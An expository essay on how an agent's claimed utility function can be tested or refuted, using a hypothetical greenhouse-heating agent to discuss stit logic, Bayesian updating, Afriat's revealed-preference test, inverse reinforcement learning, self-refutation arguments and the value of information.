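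The tribe could test its belief by skipping the ritual once. If it gave a probability of 0.01 to the hypothesis that the sun rises anyway, skipping the ritual would show whether the hypothesis was true, with an expected information gain of 0.08 bits. If the tribe were completely certain of its belief, it would expect to learn nothing, so even a tribe that cared only about knowledge would have no reason to run the test. If it skipped the ritual anyway, the sun would rise, but Bayes' rule cannot revise beliefs after an event that had a probability of zero. Halpern and colleagues therefore give their agents a separate set of beliefs to adopt after such events.

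Stit logic, named after the phrase "seeing to it that", describes actions by what they guarantee. *Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) sets it out using a tree of possible futures. At each moment, an agent's options divide the possible futures into cells, and acting means restricting the future to one cell. The agent sees to it that φ if φ is true in every future in the cell it chooses. (Stit logicians use "history" for a complete course of events, but elsewhere in this discussion a history contains only what has happened so far.)

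Under this definition, an agent that lights the stove also sees to it that there is frost outside, because every future contains the frost. A stricter version, deliberative stit, also requires that φ could have been false. This requirement excludes the frost for much the same reason that a utility function of the outdoor temperature is trivial for the greenhouse agent.

In the epistemic version, an agent *knowingly* sees to it that φ if it knows that it is seeing to it that φ. Ramírez Abarca illustrates the difference with a bomb squad. Two bombs are connected, and the correct wire to cut in each depends on which detonators a colleague, Ethan, has disabled. He has disabled only one, so cutting the red wire of the other bomb will set it off. In one case, Luther doesn't know this and cuts the red wire because it is more likely to be the right one. In another, Luther has found out what Ethan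 did but secretly works for the terrorists and cuts the red wire anyway. Luther sees to it that the bomb explodes in both cases, but only in the second does he do so knowingly.

Suppose an observer claims that Luther wants to save the building. Only the second version refutes this claim, because in the first Luther chose the wire that seemed safer. Refuting it doesn't require Luther to know what each wire does, however. If he had merely thought that the red wire would probably set off the bomb and the green one probably wouldn't, cutting the red wire would still have counted against the claim.

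### Why experiments cannot push a belief

An agent might want to believe something in particular, such as that its coin favours heads. Before it runs an experiment, the average of the probabilities it expects to have afterwards, weighted by how likely each result is, equals its present probability:

Σₒ P(o) · P(H | o) = Σₒ P(H and o) = P(H)

The first step uses the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because exactly one of the possible observations will occur. In the coin example, the agent's probability is equally likely to move to 0.9 or 0.1, so the average is 0.5. After one head, its probability is 0.9. A second toss has a 0.82 chance of raising it to 0.988 and a 0.18 chance of lowering it to 0.5, so the average is still 0.9.

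The agent can choose experiments that will probably raise its belief slightly, but only by accepting a small chance of a large fall. Choosing when to stop doesn't help much either. Suppose its belief starts at 0.5 and it plans to keep tossing a coin until its belief reaches at least 0.9. If it succeeds with probability q, its average final belief is at least 0.9q. This average must be 0.5, so q is at most 5/9.

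An agent expects a fair experiment to leave its probability unchanged on average, which makes it hard to fake a goal of holding a particular belief by running experiments. Information gain, however, counts movement in either direction and is never negative, so the same experiment can still be worth 0.531 bits to the agent.

The result assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule and remembers what it did. If it lit the lamp, forgot doing so and then read 20 °C, it would become confident that the air was warm, and it could have predicted this in advance. Ramírez Abarca includes a "no forget" condition in the logic, which requires that an agent that can tell two situations apart at one moment can still tell apart what follows from them at the next.

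The experiment must also not change the fact it tests. Tossing a coin doesn't change its bias, and a thermometer barely changes the air temperature, but a heater warms the air.

### Coming to know a temperature by setting it

Suppose the grower repairs the heater and fits a thermostat that brings the air to exactly 20 °C within an hour. At noon, the agent again thinks that 2, 12, 17 and 20 °C are equally likely. If nobody interferes, the temperature will stay the same until one o'clock. The agent can read the accurate thermometer and do nothing else, run the heater without reading the thermometer first, or switch on the lamp and then read the thermometer. The heater leaves no record of how long it had to work.

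| Action | Knows the air temperature at one o'clock | Expected information about the air at noon | Can act later on the noon temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the thermometer | Yes | 2 bits | Yes |
| Run the heater | Yes | 0 bits | No |
| Switch on the lamp | No | 0 bits | No |

The heater gives the agent knowledge under the partition definition, because the air is at 20 °C in every world that the agent can't rule out at one o'clock. In epistemic stit terms, the agent has knowingly seen to it that the air is at 20 °C. If the agent's target was to know the current temperature, it has really reached that target.

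Whether anyone else can act at the same time affects when an agent knows the result of its choice. Ramírez Abarca distinguishes *ex ante* knowledge, which an agent has whatever it chooses; *ex interim* knowledge, which it has after choosing but before learning what others have done; and *ex post* knowledge, which it has after everyone has acted. If the agent is alone, it knows as soon as it chooses the heater that the air will reach 20 °C. If the grower might open the windows at the same moment, the agent has to wait until it can see what happened, and it has not by itself seen to it that the air is warm.

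In Bayesian terms, the answer depends on which temperature the hypotheses are about. For the temperature at noon, all four probabilities stay at 1/4. The agent has learned nothing and has destroyed the evidence it could have used to find out. For the temperature at one o'clock, the probability of 20 °C is 1/4 if the agent does nothing and 1 if it runs the heater. The probability rises to 1 when the agent decides to run the heater, so a reading of 20 °C an hour later provides no information. The expected-posterior result still holds, because the agent was already certain of that reading.

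A careless measure of information gain could nevertheless count 2 bits for running the heater. Suppose a program calculates the entropy of the agent's beliefs about "the air temperature" and gets 2 bits at noon and 0 at one o'clock. Running the heater then gets the same score as reading the thermometer. If the designers wanted the agent to find out about the greenhouse, it could get the score without doing so. To prevent this, a utility function based on information gain would have to specify the time each hypothesis refers to.

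Garrabrant's definition leads to a different difficulty. For simplicity, suppose the air will be at 20 °C at one o'clock if the agent runs the heater and at 12 °C if it doesn't, so the temperature depends only on the agent's action. If the agent knew this temperature when it chose, it could run the heater exactly when the air was going to be at 12 °C, which is contradictory. So it can't know the temperature yet. Once it has committed to the heater, all its remaining policies lead to 20 °C. The agent then knows the temperature, but only trivially, because there are no longer different cases to respond to. It can't do anything at one o'clock that it couldn't have done by assuming 20 °C. This seems to be neither learning nor faking, unless the designers wanted the agent to be able to respond to the temperature it found.

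An agent can fix other facts in the same way. If its goal is to know how many seedlings are alive, it can count them, or it can leave the windows open on a frosty night and be sure that none survive. Either way, it knows the number alive the next morning, but it knows how many were alive the evening before only if it counted them.

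## Refuting a utility function by acting against it

An observer who claims that the greenhouse agent scores the air temperature can't predict its choices without also specifying its beliefs, options and horizon. Once these are fixed, so is the value v of every option, and there is an exact condition for refutation:

choosing a after history h refutes the claim if and only if v(ha′) > v(ha) for some available action a′

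The observer needs to find only one option better than the agent's choice, not the best option. Opening the windows in a frost has a utility of 0 and doing nothing has a utility of 0.2, so an agent that opens the windows refutes the claim whether or not the observer knows about the stove.

If two options tie under a utility function u, the agent can choose either without refuting u. The observer can break the tie by improving one option slightly, for example by offering a heater that brings the air half a degree closer to 20 °C. An agent with utility function u must then take the improved option. If it still sometimes takes the other one, it was not indifferent between the original options as u requires. It may have been unable to compare them.

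### Saving the claim after the choice

An observer who is attached to u can keep it after a bad choice by giving up one of the other assumptions.

The agent's beliefs are the easiest to change. Suppose the agent gives probability p to a mild day, on which opening the windows would bring the air to 20 °C, and probability 1 − p to a frost. Opening the windows has an expected utility of p, compared with 0.7 for the stove. If p is 0.7 or more, the agent can open the windows and still have a utility function based on the air temperature.

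Changing the options is harder, because the observer has to suppose that the agent could not have taken any of the better actions. Supposing that the stove had run out of fuel isn't enough, since doing nothing would still have been better than opening the windows. But the window motor might have jammed, so that the windows were going to open anyway. In that case the agent made no choice that could count for or against u.

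The observer can also lengthen the horizon. Suppose the greenhouse has a large stove that can keep the air at 20 °C, but the agent must air the building for an hour before lighting that stove. Over n hours, airing first earns n − 1 and using the small stove throughout earns 0.7n. The small stove is better over three hours (2.1 against 2), but airing first is better over four (3 against 2.8). An observer who had assumed that only the next hour counted can therefore save the claim by assuming that the next four count.

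Each of these changes leads to new predictions. An agent that expected a mild day should close the windows when it sees the temperature fall to 2 °C, and an agent with a four-hour plan should light the large stove in the second hour. If the agent doesn't act as predicted, the observer needs another excuse. The observer can always find one, just as some utility function always fits a finished history, and so has to state the beliefs, options and horizon in advance along with u.

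### Afriat's test

Economists have a test that doesn't require the observer to name a particular utility function. It comes from a theorem Afriat proved in 1967, which Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) survey in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. Suppose the greenhouse agent has 5 coins a week to spend on coal and wood, which it can buy in any quantity.

| Week | Price of coal | Price of wood | Purchase | Cost | Cost of the other week's purchase |
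|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 coal, 2 wood | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 coal, 1 wood | 5 | 4 |

Write (1, 2) for one sack of coal and two of wood. In week 1, the agent could have bought (2, 1) and spent the remaining coin on another sack of coal, giving it (3, 1). If more fuel is always better, its purchases imply the following:

week 1: U(1, 2) ≥ U(3, 1) > U(2, 1)

week 2: U(2, 1) ≥ U(1, 3) > U(1, 2)

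Each purchase would need a higher utility than the other, so no such function exists. The agent has refuted every utility function that always increases with the amount of fuel, including ones the observer has never thought of.

The assumption that more is always better can be weakened to local non-satiation, which means that arbitrarily close to any bundle of goods there is another the agent likes better. Since (2, 1) cost less than the agent had in week 1, the agent could have afforded a better bundle near it, and the contradiction follows as before. A constant utility function is not locally non-satiated, and it fits any purchases. Dziewulski and colleagues note that without some restriction of this kind, the claim that someone maximises utility has no testable implications.

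Afriat showed that cycles like this are the only obstacle. A locally non-satiated utility function fits a finite list of purchases unless the list contains a chain in which each bundle cost at least as much as the next one would have at the time, the last leads back to the first, and at least one of the alternatives was strictly cheaper. One can check this by looking for a number uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each week t, such that for every pair of weeks s and t:

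uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ · (cost in week t of the week-s bundle − spending in week t)

For the fuel purchases, this requires u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −λ₁ − λ₂, which is impossible because both λ's are positive. If the agent had instead bought (3, 1) in week 1 and (1, 3) in week 2, each bundle would have cost 7 in the other week, and the inequalities would hold with both u's equal to 0 and both λ's equal to 1. For x sacks of coal and y of wood, these values give a utility function that explains the purchases, namely the smaller of x + 2y − 5 and 2x + y − 5.

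The contradiction remains even if the agent also values unspent money. Week 1's purchase implies that (1, 2) and no coins is at least as good as (2, 1) and one coin, which is better than (2, 1) and no coins. Week 2's purchase implies that (2, 1) and no coins is at least as good as (1, 2) and one coin, which is better than (1, 2) and no coins. The observer can still avoid the contradiction by assuming different beliefs or a different horizon for the agent. The agent may have thought that the coal was damp in week 1, or may have had wood left over in week 2.

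Real buyers often fail Afriat's test, so economists measure how badly they fail. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest fraction of the budget that can be used in the comparisons without producing a contradiction. Here the index is 0.8. At that level, each purchase only has to be at least as good as the bundles that cost up to 4 coins. The agent's choices fit an ordinary utility function if we allow it to waste up to a fifth of its money.

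The test is stricter if the observer knows the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent has 2 coins. A contract that pays one coin if there is a frost costs 2 coins, and a contract that pays one coin if there isn't costs 1. The agent buys a frost contract. A single purchase can't create a cycle, so it passes Afriat's test. But if the agent thinks frost and no frost are equally likely, two no-frost contracts would have given it the same chance of winning twice as much. Dziewulski and colleagues use an example with these prices to show that the choice conflicts with every utility function that ranks an equal chance of a larger prize higher.

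The purchase could make sense if the agent thought there was a 0.8 chance of frost, or if it thought frost was as likely as not but needed money more on a frosty night. The bet alone doesn't show whether the agent has an unusual belief or an unusual need.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer usually knows how the environment works, but not the agent's reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. For an environment with finitely many states, the condition is:

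(P_π − Pₐ)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

R lists the reward for each state, γ is the discount factor, and I is the identity matrix. P_π and Pₐ give the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. Multiplying R by (I − γP_π)⁻¹ gives the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows the policy. The condition therefore requires that no action leads, on average, to better states than the policy's action does.

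Suppose the greenhouse is always either cold or warm. Heating makes it warm for the next hour, and resting lets it go cold. If the agent always heats, the condition reduces to R(warm) ≥ R(cold), and we can infer nothing more from the policy. Rewards of 1 for warm and 0 for cold satisfy it, as do 100 and 99, or 5 and 5. The last pair is constant, so it fits every policy.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* separates ambiguities that behaviour can never resolve from those that disappear if the experimenter can watch the agent in several environments. Adding 99 to every reward, so that 1 and 0 become 100 and 99, never affects behaviour in any environment, and neither does multiplying every reward by a positive number. But suppose warm air is worth 1 and cold air 0, and the experimenter wants to know what lukewarm air is worth. The agent can choose between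 certain lukewarm air and a heater that makes the air warm with probability q and leaves it cold otherwise. If it chooses the lukewarm air, lukewarm must be worth at least q. By setting q to the midpoint of the remaining range each time, the experimenter can find the value to within about a thousandth in ten choices.

However, repeating the experiments doesn't rule out a constant reward. An agent with a constant reward can behave exactly like one that wants warm air, so a method that always detected constant rewards would sometimes mistake an agent with a real goal for one that has none.

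Varying the discount factor can also help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents that earn a bonus for randomness in their choices, so they choose better options more often but not always. Watching such an agent pursue the same reward under two discount factors can identify the reward up to a constant. For example, the earlier reward for changes in temperature cancelled out at a discount factor of 0.9, so no choice could refute it. If the agent keeps that reward but discounts by 0.5, warming the air to 17 °C and keeping it there earns 3.3 − 1.7 = 1.6, compared with −2.4 for doing nothing, so the agent's choice can refute the reward.

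These methods assume that the agent plans well or makes mistakes of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's competence and biases. Any reward function then fits any policy, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that policy. An agent that lights the stove may want warm air and plan well, or it may want cold air and always choose what is worst for its goal. These two agents behave the same way however many environments the observer tries.

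An observer can't identify an agent's reward just by preferring the simplest explanation of its behaviour. Any planner and reward that explain a policy also generate it, so a program for them can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Combining a planner that ignores its reward with a reward of zero adds very little to that shortest program, so this pair is among the simplest explanations. Reversing both the planner and the reward in an explanation gives the same policy and adds only a few symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann limit this argument to "reasonable" programming languages, because one could design a language in which any chosen explanation is short, but they admit that the term has no settled definition. They conclude that the observer needs assumptions about which mistakes or goals are plausible, and that these can't be derived from behaviour.

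An observer of a real machine can also defend u by blaming the bad choice on bad planning. This explanation doesn't work for an ideal agent, which maximises expected utility by definition.

### Recovering an agent's beliefs

An observer could no longer invent beliefs to save a claim if there were some way to find out what the agent really believes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this is possible for agents that can achieve many different goals on request. The environment must have finitely many states that the agent can observe and move between, with probabilities that don't change. The agent must achieve every goal of up to n successive subgoals with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. An observer who can ask what the agent would do for each goal can then estimate the probability P of any transition between states,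 with an error of at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is 0.35, δ is 0.1 and n is 41, the error is at most about 0.11.

The method offers the agent two ways to succeed. Suppose a heater has an unknown probability of starting on each attempt. The agent can press a green button and succeed if the heater starts at most k times in 20 attempts, or press a red button and succeed if it starts more than k times. If the true probability is 0.35, red is the better choice at k = 6, with a 0.58 chance of success, and green is better at k = 7, with a 0.60 chance. An agent that always makes the better choice will switch buttons between these two values, so an observer can infer that the heater starts about a third of the time.

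*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half. At one half, the agent could choose between green and red by coin toss every time, which would reveal nothing.

These results are of limited help in testing u. Richens and colleagues infer a model of the world from a policy and a goal, so an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal can't use their method to learn its beliefs and then use those beliefs to test the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning can infer the goal from the policy, but it needs a model of the world to do so. The observer could avoid this circle by first giving the agent tasks to find out what it knows, and then watching what it does without an assigned task. This requires the agent to try its best at the tasks.

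The theorem also recovers the true probabilities of the environment, because it assumes that the agent is good at achieving goals. An agent that mistook a frost for a mild day would fail at many tasks involving windows, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. If the observer has checked that the agent succeeds at these tasks, the observer can no longer credibly claim that the agent opened the windows because it thought the day was mild. However, an agent can succeed almost all the time without knowing much about very rare events, so the observer can still attribute false beliefs about those events to the agent.

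The agent must also plan more than one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate goals give no useful bounds on the probabilities. Such an agent only has to know which action is more likely to work, so it makes the same choice whether two heaters start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

Cifuentes shows that the results hold even if the agent can't tell any of the environment's states apart. The goals still refer to the real states, so the agent has to compare their probabilities, although it may achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals refer only to observations, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. An observer who tests the greenhouse agent only with goals about thermometer readings may therefore learn nothing about its beliefs about the air. The observer needs to know those beliefs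 to tell whether the agent scores the air or the thermometer.

### Testing one's own utility function

An agent testing its own utility function has to guess less about its beliefs and options than an outside observer does. Jessica Taylor, who has written about free choice and decision theory, considers falsifiability from the point of view of an agent that can observe, think and act. She treats a statement as falsifiable if, supposing it is false, the agent has a policy that would reveal that. An agent can test "striking this match will light it" by striking the match, but the statement isn't falsifiable for an agent that can't strike it.

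Statements about the agent's own actions are different, because the agent can make them false. It can falsify "I will light the stove" by doing anything else. Taylor extends this to "I will take the action that program f outputs". If the agent can run f, it can learn the output and take a different action. She concludes that such a statement can't hold as a law for that agent.

"My utility function is u" implies "I will take one of the actions with the highest value v". To falsify this, the agent only has to find two actions with different values and take the worse one. It doesn't have to work out which action is best, which could take too long or, for AIXI, be impossible to compute. If u is trivial, every action is among the best, so no action can falsify the statement.

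The agent has to make this comparison before it acts. Taylor considers an agent that suspects it is running on a particular computer and tries to disprove this by doing something different from what the computer does at a certain time. The agent can't simulate the computer to find out what it will do, because the simulation would reach that time too late. Comparing two options by u can take much less time than this simulation, so an agent can work out that opening the windows is worse than doing nothing while it still has time to open them.

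The agent must also know which utility function the observer has in mind. A commenter on Taylor's account pointed out that an agent can't deliberately falsify a prediction it hasn't heard. But if the observer announces the claim, the announcement becomes part of the agent's history, and the observer must again work out what an agent with u would do after hearing it.

It is less clear whether an agent that really has u can falsify the claim that it does. The agent can open the windows, since the motor works and nothing will stop it, but it won't, because having u includes choosing the best option by u. The claim can still be falsifiable, since that depends on what would happen if it were false. If the best action for the agent's real goal in some situation is not among the best by u, the agent can show that the claim is false by pursuing its real goal there. Taylor's stronger conclusion, that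 an agent can falsify such statements at will, seems to require that u not determine the agent's choices.

### The motive for a deliberate refutation

Suppose an ideal agent hears that it scores the air temperature and opens the windows to prove that it doesn't. It needs a reason to do this, and u doesn't provide one:

1. Suppose the agent's utility function is u.
2. It takes an action that is worse by u, in order to show that it doesn't have u.
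3. An ideal agent gives up expected utility under u only if it values something that u leaves out.
4. Its utility function is therefore not u, which contradicts the first step.

The refutation is genuine, but it shows that the agent had some other goal when it acted, not that it escaped a goal it once had. This other goal may be a wish to be unpredictable or to prove the observer wrong.

The observer can estimate how strong this motive is. Let d be the value the agent places on proving its point, in the same units as u. It will prefer opening the windows to lighting the stove only if d is at least 0.7. An agent with d = 0.3 would keep the windows closed, but might light the stove at half strength and leave the air at 15 °C. The half-strength fire gives it 0.5 for the temperature and 0.3 for proving its point. The total of 0.8 is more than the 0.7 it would get from using the stove fully. Acts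 of defiance that sacrifice little utility can therefore reveal motives too weak to produce acts that sacrifice more.

An action that seems to go against u can sometimes maximize it. The grower might offer the agent a better heater if the agent can prove that it doesn't care about the air temperature. An agent that cares only about the air temperature could then open the windows for an hour to get warmer air for the rest of the winter. The grower would think the agent had refuted the claim, but the agent would have maximized u over the longer horizon.

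Leaving the decision to chance doesn't avoid the puzzle. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between lighting the stove and opening the windows, its expected utility is 0.35, so agreeing to follow the coin already requires another motive. A real agent might open the windows by mistake, which would still count against the claim that it maximises u but would not be a deliberate test.

The observer could then add the motive to the utility function, so that it rewards both warm air and proving the point. The agent could try to refute this new claim too, but would need a further motive to do so. One might try to end this sequence with a utility function c that gives 1 to any action that refutes the claim that the agent has c, and 0 to any other action.

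The utility function c gives an action a score of 1 if it refutes the claim that the agent has c, and 0 otherwise. An action refutes that claim only if another available action scores higher. Since no action can score higher than 1, an action that scores 1 cannot refute the claim. Every action therefore scores 0 and none refutes the claim, which makes c trivial. An agent that cares only about refuting its own utility function gains nothing by trying, but this argument does not apply if the agent also values what it learns from the attempt.

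## Whether a test can refute the claim that an agent seeks knowledge

An agent that wants knowledge may learn something by acting against its own utility function, so an attempt to refute that function could serve its goal. Suppose Ada wonders whether she really values knowledge, and tests herself by leaving an interesting letter unopened. One can argue that the test must fail:

1. Anyone who tests what she values acts in order to find something out.
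2. To act in order to find something out is to value knowledge.
3. Therefore, no deliberate test can show that she doesn't value knowledge.

Testing for a goal other than knowledge can require a sacrifice. If Ada burns a banknote to find out whether she values money, she shows that she wanted the answer more than the banknote. But if her utility function is a measure of knowledge, it already includes what she learns from the test, so the test may not be a sacrifice.

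### Denials that refute themselves

The legal philosopher John Finnis argued in a similar way that truth is worth knowing. Brandon (1982), in *Quantifiers and the Pursuit of Truth*, sets out the argument and the theory of self-refutation behind it, which Finnis took from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Someone who shouts "I'm not shouting" refutes herself only because she shouts it, and she could write the same words down without any trouble. "I'm not thinking anything" is harder to rescue, since nobody can assert it, even silently, without making it false. Finnis puts "truth is not worth knowing" in the same class. In a shortened form, his argument is:

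1. Anyone who seriously asserts a statement is committed to believing that it is worth asserting because it is true.
2. She is therefore committed to believing that truth is worth knowing.
3. If she asserts that truth is not worth knowing, she is also committed to believing that.
4. She is therefore committed to two contradictory beliefs.

Brandon largely grants the first step but rejects the second. A person who asserts something is committed to the value of at least one truth, the one she is asserting. Finnis's argument requires her to be committed to the value of truth in general, and Brandon thinks the abstract noun "truth" hides the difference between "some truths" and "all truths".

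The argument about tests has the same gap. If the greenhouse agent covers its thermometer to find out whether it can, it wanted the answer to that one question, but it may still not care how cold the air is or why the heater broke.

Brandon also points out that a statement can be true even if a particular person can never coherently assert it. Descartes could not coherently think "I am not thinking", but now that he is dead, it is true that he isn't thinking. Similarly, a person who never wanted to find anything out could not discover this by testing herself, because she would never run the test. Someone else could discover it by watching her.

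### Aims that belong to action

Some philosophers, called constitutivists, think that certain aims are part of action itself, so nobody can act without having them. They usually compare action to chess, where a person who isn't trying to checkmate her opponent isn't really playing. According to Katsafanas, Christine Korsgaard thinks the principle built into action is self-constitution, which means that people make themselves into agents by acting, while David Velleman thinks that action aims at self-understanding.

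Velleman's version comes closer to a goal of knowledge. In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason* (2004), he holds that an agent wants to know what it is doing, in terms that help explain why it is doing it. It ensures this by doing something only once it knows that it will. A reason for an action is a consideration that would make the action intelligible to the agent. For example, if a man shopping for shoes realises he doesn't need any, his shopping becomes harder for him to understand, so the realisation is a reason against it.

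Velleman also considers people who try to fail, such as a footballer who tries to lose. According to Velleman, she is trying to fail in an attempt to win. If she gives up that attempt and just aims to lose, she is no longer playing, so there is no game for her to lose. By analogy, an agent that tried to act without understanding itself would still have to understand what it was trying to do.

However, Velleman's aim is much narrower than a general desire for knowledge. An agent can know exactly what it is doing when it covers its thermometer, yet learn nothing about the greenhouse. Information gain doesn't measure this aim. The agent knows what it will do because it has decided to do it, much as it knew that the air would reach 20 °C once it had decided to run the heater, so it gains no bits by watching itself carry out the decision. An agent could satisfy Velleman's aim for years by doing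 the same thing every day, whereas an agent that maximises information gain would look for something new.

It also isn't clear that an aim of this kind belongs in a utility function. Velleman says that agents don't understand the aim built into action as an end they are pursuing. He adds that people cannot step outside their drive to understand, but this doesn't mean they must approve of it.

### Why be an agent at all?

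The best-known objection to constitutivism comes from Enoch's *Agency, shmagency* (2006). Enoch supposes that action has a built-in aim, but asks why anybody should care about being an agent. He imagines a "shmagent", which is much like an agent but lacks that aim and is happy without it. Silverstein's *The Shmagency Question* (2015) explains the objection with chess. The rules and aim of chess determine the correct move, but if the building is about to collapse, the player has no reason to make that move and should leave. Likewise, Enoch argues, an aim built into agency gives someone reasons only if she has a reason to be an agent.

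Velleman answers that anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already thinking about what to do, and so is already an agent. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, develops this answer. A player can consider whether to go on playing chess without playing chess, but nobody can consider whether to go on acting without exercising agency, because weighing reasons is something agents do. A shmagent who demanded a reason to become an agent would already be asking for and giving reasons.

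Korsgaard calls agency our "plight", which suggests that nobody can escape it. Silverstein replies that people escape it all the time, for example by falling asleep. He also reports Enoch's point that being unable to escape something doesn't give it authority. A person falling from a great height can't stop, but that is no reason to fall. Silverstein rejects Enoch's objection because he thinks questions about one's reasons make sense only from an agent's point of view.

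This dispute is about whether an aim gives an agent reasons. To refute a utility function, an observer only needs to find that the agent's choices don't fit it, which doesn't require persuading the agent of anything. Even if Ferrero is right that nobody can question agency from outside, an observer can still watch what an agent does.

The objection does, however, suggest the case of a machine that runs a self-test every hour because it is programmed to. It behaves like an agent that wants to find something out, but it would still run the test if the grower arranged for every result to be deleted before the machine could use it. The machine isn't acting in order to find out, so the argument about tests doesn't apply to it. An observer therefore can't assume that an apparent test shows an interest in the result.

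An agent can also investigate whether to stop investigating. Silverstein mentions people who make themselves unconscious so that nobody can torture or blackmail them. A knowledge-seeking agent might switch itself off overnight to save its battery for an eclipse, which would be consistent with its goal if it expected to learn more that way. If it concluded that it would learn more by staying on but switched itself off permanently anyway, that would refute the claim that it seeks knowledge, even though it had investigated the question first.

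### Finding out as a means

Suppose the greenhouse agent cares only about the air temperature, and lights the stove for a minute to find out whether it works. It values knowledge in the sense that it gives something up to get it, but it doesn't value knowledge for its own sake, since it would have no interest in the stove if it couldn't use it to warm the air.

The claim that acting to find out means valuing knowledge is true in the first sense, but the same argument then applies to many other things. To learn the result of a test, an agent has to keep running until the result arrives and remember what it was testing, so no deliberate test could show that it places no value on staying switched on or on its memory. If valuing knowledge instead means wanting it for its own sake, the agent with the stove is a counterexample.

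Formal work on rational belief makes a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) separates the purely epistemic value of a belief state from the practical value of the choices it leads to. Pettigrew's *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (2024) treats the pragmatic and epistemic value of gathering evidence separately.

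An agent can also want knowledge for its own sake without wanting only knowledge. Finnis, for example, thinks of knowledge as one basic good among several. The greenhouse agent might have this utility function:

U = utility of the air temperature + k · information gain in bits

A test that the agent ran purely out of curiosity would show that k, the value of one bit, is greater than 0. The agent might still care about the temperature.

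Finally, some deliberate refutations aren't tests. If Ada already knows she doesn't care what is in the letter, and burns it unread to prove this to a friend, she isn't trying to find anything out, so the argument gives her no reason to think she must fail. If she would have learned something by reading the letter, and expected to learn less by burning it, she has refuted the claim that she maximises knowledge.

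### How much a test can teach

An agent that really does care only about knowledge still can't justify every loss by calling it a test. Suppose, as before, that a reading from its thermometer is worth 2 bits. It can either take the reading or cover the thermometer to see whether its mechanical arm is able to do so. If it gives probability 0.95 to the arm working, the test is worth:

−0.95 · log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 · log₂ 0.05 = 0.286 bits

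If only the next hour counts, the agent expects to lose 1.714 bits by covering the thermometer, so covering it refutes the claim that the agent maximises information gain. The agent would still expect a loss if it were less sure of the arm, because a test with two possible results has an expected gain of at most 1 bit, reached when both results are equally likely. To save the claim, an observer would have to suppose that covering the thermometer teaches the agent something else, or that knowing about the arm will lead to at least 1.714 more bits later.

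In Ring and Orseau's formula for the value of an action, the agent assigns probabilities to observations given its actions, but not to the actions themselves. It therefore gains information only from what it observes after acting, not from choosing the action. The reply could be made that an agent also learns something about its character when it covers its own thermometer, namely that it is willing to do so, but this doesn't fit the formula.

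An agent might nevertheless predict its own choices and count what it learns about them. Suppose someone offers it a free toss of the earlier coin of unknown bias, which is worth 0.531 bits. If the agent gives probability q to accepting, its total gain from each choice is:

accept: log₂(1/q) + 0.531

decline: log₂(1/(1 − q))

When q is 0.9, the agent gains 0.683 bits by accepting and 3.322 by declining, because declining would surprise it. But if the agent can work this out, it should expect to decline, which removes the surprise. The two gains are equal when q is about 0.59. An agent that predicted itself accurately could therefore choose at random, accepting about 59% of the time, and neither choice would refute the claim that it has this goal.

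This seems to be the best defence of the idea that a knowledge-seeking agent can always learn enough from acting against its goal. It works only if the goal rewards the agent for surprising itself. Even then, repeated offers could refute the claim, because an agent that was offered a new coin every day and nearly always declined would have learned to expect its own refusals. If the utility function counts only what the agent learns about the world outside it, a single refusal of the free toss refutes the claim.

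### Why accepting free information proves little

An agent that never declined free information might appear to love knowledge. But a theorem proved by the statistician I. J. Good in 1967 shows that an agent with quite different goals can behave in the same way. Suppose the agent can choose an act A now, or first make a free observation with possible results e and then choose. Write U(A | e) for the expected utility of A given the result e. The two options are worth:

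choose now: max over A of Σₑ P(e) · U(A | e)

look first: Σₑ P(e) · [max over A of U(A | e)]

Looking before acting is worth at least as much as acting without looking, because the agent can always ignore the result and do what it would have done anyway. Looking is worth more if some possible result would lead the agent to choose a better action.

For example, suppose the greenhouse agent cares only about the air temperature and thinks that a mild day and a frost are equally likely. Opening the windows yields a utility of 1 on a mild day and 0 in a frost, while lighting the stove yields 0.7 either way. If the agent has to choose now, it lights the stove and gets 0.7. If it can first look at an outdoor thermometer, it opens the windows on a mild day and lights the stove in a frost, which gives it 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.85 on average. Looking first raises the agent's expected utility by 0.15,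 even though it doesn't value knowledge for its own sake.

Others had this idea before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an early form of the argument in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. A note by Frank Ramsey, since published as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), contains another. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, credits both L. J. Savage and Good with the result for agents that learn things for certain, and extends it to agents whose evidence is uncertain, such as one that glimpses a thermometer in poor light.

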